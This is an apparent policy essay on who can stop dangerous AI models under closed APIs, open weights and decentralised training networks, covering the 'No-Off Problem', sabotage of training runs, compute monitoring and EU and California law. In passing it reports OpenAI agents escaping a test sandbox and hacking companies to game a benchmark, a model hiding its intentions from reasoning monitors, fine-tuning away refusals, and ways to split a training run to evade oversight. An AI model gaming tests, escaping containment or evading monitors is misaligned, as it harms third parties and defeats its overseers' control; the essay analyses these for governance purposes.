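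OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and monitors the model whenever customers let it operate tools. An owner can therefore set different limits for different customers and change them at any time. OpenAI accepts that these limits will also stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

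OpenAI also withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for weeks under export controls and then returned. A government could interrupt both models by dealing with one company, which could later restore them.

This control is useful only if the owner notices the problem in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, points out that this incident did not involve open weights. OpenAI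 believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, so the weak point was the company's own testing. OpenAI has also found that Astra can sometimes hide its intentions from the systems that monitor its intermediate reasoning, at least when researchers tell it to try.

### Published weights: nobody can recall them

CFG writes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". People who download a model can also train away its refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. CFG adds that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

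Governments can still limit the damage in some ways. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately give everyone its abilities, because running a large model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres. A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model. That would make it harder to run thousands of attacks at once, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker with a few machines, since two Apple desktop computers are enough to run Muse Spark Open.

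Published weights also limit what a closed developer's restrictions can achieve. If open models catch up with Astra at hacking as quickly as they have with earlier closed models, OpenAI's restrictions will have given defenders only months to repair their systems.

The release of Kimi K3 set off a public argument about open weights in July 2026. It prompted a large group of companies to urge Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft published their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is dated 24 July. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, as well as Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

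The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not safe either, because thieves can steal them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. They say that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves important technology in the hands of a few companies. They also argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect.

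They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for an API, which the owner can change once harm appears, but much less so for released weights, because other people will already have copies by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's published position. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do little for safety, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks China would have to take part for this to work.

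He disagreed most about whether openness favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. I think he is right about biology. The letter's case is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it within days. However, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders, so a company can help them without publishing anything, though in this case OpenAI decides who counts as a defender.

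Both sides had money at stake. Amodei's company sells closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud hosting or products built on open models.

### A protocol: the No-Off Problem

A protocol model, trained and run as Long proposes, would have no owner to switch it off and no complete copy for anyone to alter. Long calls the lack of anyone who could switch it off the "No-Off Problem" and regards it as the core risk of his proposal. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a protocol model would keep running as long as the remaining machines could hold it. Stopping it, Long writes, would require all participants to withdraw their machines within a short time.

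A model split across many owners' machines could stop working before all of them left. Pluralis-8B had seven parts, so seven machines holding one part each could run it. If a hundred machines served such a model, 93 could leave and it would still answer, though for fewer users, as long as the remaining seven held all the parts between them. But if the parts were spread evenly over the hundred machines, each part would have only about 14 copies. If the owners of all 14 copies of one part left before anyone else downloaded it, the model would stop and couldn't be restarted unless somebody had a backup.

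Those 14 owners would have to find each other first. Keeping more copies of each part makes the model harder to stop, but it also makes it easier for one participant to collect a matching set. A network that protects its weights well would therefore be somewhat easier to shut down.

Earnings make it harder to leave, because participants who do so give up their income, and newcomers have to turn down the chance to earn it. The more capable the model, the more there is to give up. Suppose a thousand machines each earn $10 a day from running a model and are idle half the time, as the outsiders' machines were in Pluralis-8B. If 900 owners leave for safety reasons, the remaining hundred can fill their idle hours and earn $20 each, so people who ignore the danger earn more when others leave because of it.

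Long adds that a model able to influence people could keep attracting new machines, whether or not it has any awareness. This could happen because its safety training failed or because someone trained it to do so.

Ethereum is the closest precedent for a large network stopping. Its community ended mining in September 2022 by switching to different software, which shows that thousands of independent owners can stop something profitable for most of them. But Ethereum's developers had prepared the change for years, and there would be much less time to stop a dangerous model. The coin's holders also had their own reasons to want the change, and some miners carried on with a breakaway version.

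#### Stopping a run from outside

Outsiders could also sabotage a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining the network and sending in bad gradients, which Long calls a "model derailment attack". Whether this works depends on how the network checks results.

In the earlier example of spot checks, the network checks one in every hundred pieces of work, and anyone caught sending bad work loses a deposit of a little over $100. An attacker therefore loses about $1 per bad piece on average, so spoiling a million pieces would cost roughly $1 million. Someone seeking profit would have no reason to spend that, but a government could easily afford it. If the network could check every piece cheaply and without error, the attacker would lose the deposit every time and none of the bad work would reach the model.

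Better checking therefore protects dangerous runs as well as useful ones. Long concludes that, with near-perfect checking, physical measures such as cutting communication lines might be the only way left to stop a run. The same weakness in spot checks would also help a rival company or a hostile state wreck a harmless run, so a network would have good reason to fix it.

Long describes sabotage only during training. To sabotage a model already in use, attackers would have to return wrong results to its users. The network could drop the machines that did so, and the weights would suffer no lasting damage.

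No network has yet had the No-Off Problem in full, because somebody could have stopped each training run. Pluralis could exclude any machine from its run by refusing to renew that machine's credentials. Covenant AI's participants depended on Cloudflare's storage and on whoever controlled their pay, as the dispute over Bittensor showed. Nobody can now control Covenant-72B, but only because Covenant AI published the weights.

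### Whether a protocol would lower the risk overall

Despite the No-Off Problem, Long argues that a protocol would be safer on balance than leaving frontier models to a few companies. One of his reasons is that companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't tell whether someone has planted harmful behaviour in a model. In a protocol, the data, the design and any later changes would be public, which Long says removes "this entire risk category".

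Covenant-72B suggests that it would not. Participants could depart from Covenant AI's published recipe, and the scoring system could have missed a harmful behaviour hidden in an otherwise useful update. Public methods make it harder for the organiser to poison a model, but a protocol lets in many more people who might try. Marin already publishes its data, methods and weights without a protocol.

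Long's strongest point is that nobody could strip the safeguards from a protocol model in private, because nobody would have the weights. Paid access has the same advantage over published weights. For protocol models, the advantage depends on the protection working, which Pluralis has tested only on small models and in simulation. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI all published the weights of the models they trained over the internet, so anyone can alter those models.

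The network would also have to restrict adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. Long mentions that users of Petals, the volunteer network for running models, can train and share adapters. If a protocol allowed this without limits, somebody could probably train an adapter that removed most of the model's refusals without needing the full model.

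Participants would change the model itself under shared rules, so many of them would have to agree to a harmful change. But Long would give more influence to those who contribute more computing. Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing power during the fastest part of its Pluralis-8B run, so votes in that proportion would have let it decide every change alone. Participants would also be voting on their own income as owners of the model, so they might well reject a restriction like OpenAI's on Astra because it would lose them customers.

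#### Concentration of power

Long's argument about power also covers influence over people's opinions. He imagines AI tutors teaching children in most schools, all running on a few companies' models. A tutor could explain integration harmlessly, but its answer to whether oligopolies are bad would shape pupils' views. People once formed such views from many competing sources.

A protocol would let the public see what went into the tutor, but pupils might still have only one source, because Long also expects the best model to take the whole market. Published weights address this concern more directly, since a school or a country can choose among several models and adapt one.

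He also expects governments and citizens of smaller countries to contribute computers to shared models and gain a say in how they work. At present, a user abroad is subject to the rules of the developer's home government, as when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended under export controls. Kryś and colleagues add that countries could train on private data without sending it across a border. But a country with few computers would have few votes, whereas Switzerland got full control of Apertus by paying for it alone.

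Long's boldest claim is that a protocol removes the competitive pressure that leads companies to take risks. He reasons that once pooled computing beats any single company's, there is more to gain from cooperating than from competing. Employees of the frontier companies described this pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement they published on 28 July 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement warns that AI research may soon speed up beyond people's ability to control the results, and that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

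The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to act together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

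Both appeals depend on having few enough companies to reach an agreement and keep it. A protocol would relieve the pressure only if it grew so large that its rivals joined it. Until then it would be another competitor, and nobody could easily promise, on behalf of its thousands of owners, that it would slow down.

I don't think Long's arguments, taken together, show that a protocol would be safer. It would spread power more widely than paid access does and protect a model from private alteration better than published weights do. But it would give up the ability to withdraw a model quickly, and that ability matters most in the emergencies that worry him.

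### Rules that depend on large data centres

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the scale of training. Governments can easily find a gigawatt data centre and set rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Spreading training over many places makes both harder, but how much harder depends on who owns the machines.

Kryś and colleagues suggest using "distributed" for one organisation's run over several sites and keeping "decentralised" for community runs without a central coordinator. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is mostly about distributed runs. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about monitoring were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even across all their sites, and governments can track their chip purchases.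 Laying fibre between sites would also require large, visible construction projects.

A developer could instead rent chips from several cloud companies so that no single one sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Suppose a developer wants to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

1. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.
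2. Split equally among ten cloud companies, that makes about 2,900 chips each.
3. At $2.74 an hour, each company would receive about $19 million.

Each of the ten would notice a customer that large, but none would know about the other nine. Heim and Pilz propose that cloud companies share information with the government. Kryś and colleagues agree that this could work but think customer checks and monitoring are developing too slowly. Low-communication methods also leave less traffic to detect. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged data only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern.

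Reinforcement learning could make monitoring even harder, as Transformer notes. In the INTELLECT-2 run, volunteers' machines did about four-fifths of the computing, so a government that watched only the central machines would have missed most of the work.

Training runs by strangers are harder to monitor than any of these, and Epoch AI concludes that they limit which models regulation can cover, insofar as enforcement relies on large data centres. Such rules can't reliably cover models that a network can train on its own, which at present are models like Covenant-72B, far below the frontier. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep leading, so they still consider export controls on chips useful. They suggest that the controls also cover memory speed and the links inside a server, because the newer training methods reduce only the traffic between distant machines.

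### Laws that assume a developer

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover models made by a group. The group's coordinator is usually the provider, though the group itself might be, and the Commission decides case by case.

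California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated" its training. Both rules use thresholds of computing:

| Rule | Training computing | Whether a decentralised run has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | Yes; Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ |
| EU presumption of "systemic risk", with stricter duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | No; a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could reach it in 100 days |
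| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | No; a network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's could reach it |

Covenant AI designed and started the training run and published the model, so it would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B under the EU's rules. Because the weights are free to use, it would be exempt from some of the paperwork. A model built to Long's plan would not be exempt, because the exemption requires public weights. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are just as easy to identify, although both runs fall below the rules' lowest threshold.

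California's wording fits a network less well because it covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model. A participant who supplied a thousandth of that would not be a developer, and a court would have to decide whether the organiser had "used" everyone else's machines. The strictest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeds $500 million. If a network paid its fees directly to thousands of unrelated owners, possibly none of them would reach that threshold.

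Neither law has a rule for a model that strangers train with no organiser. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses, but no participant in such a network could comply alone. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but SB 53 does not.

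A law could make every participant responsible instead, but the authorities would have to find them first. Pluralis checked its participants' identities before they joined, but Covenant AI let people take part anonymously. The public record of who trained Covenant AI's model consists of registrations on a blockchain.
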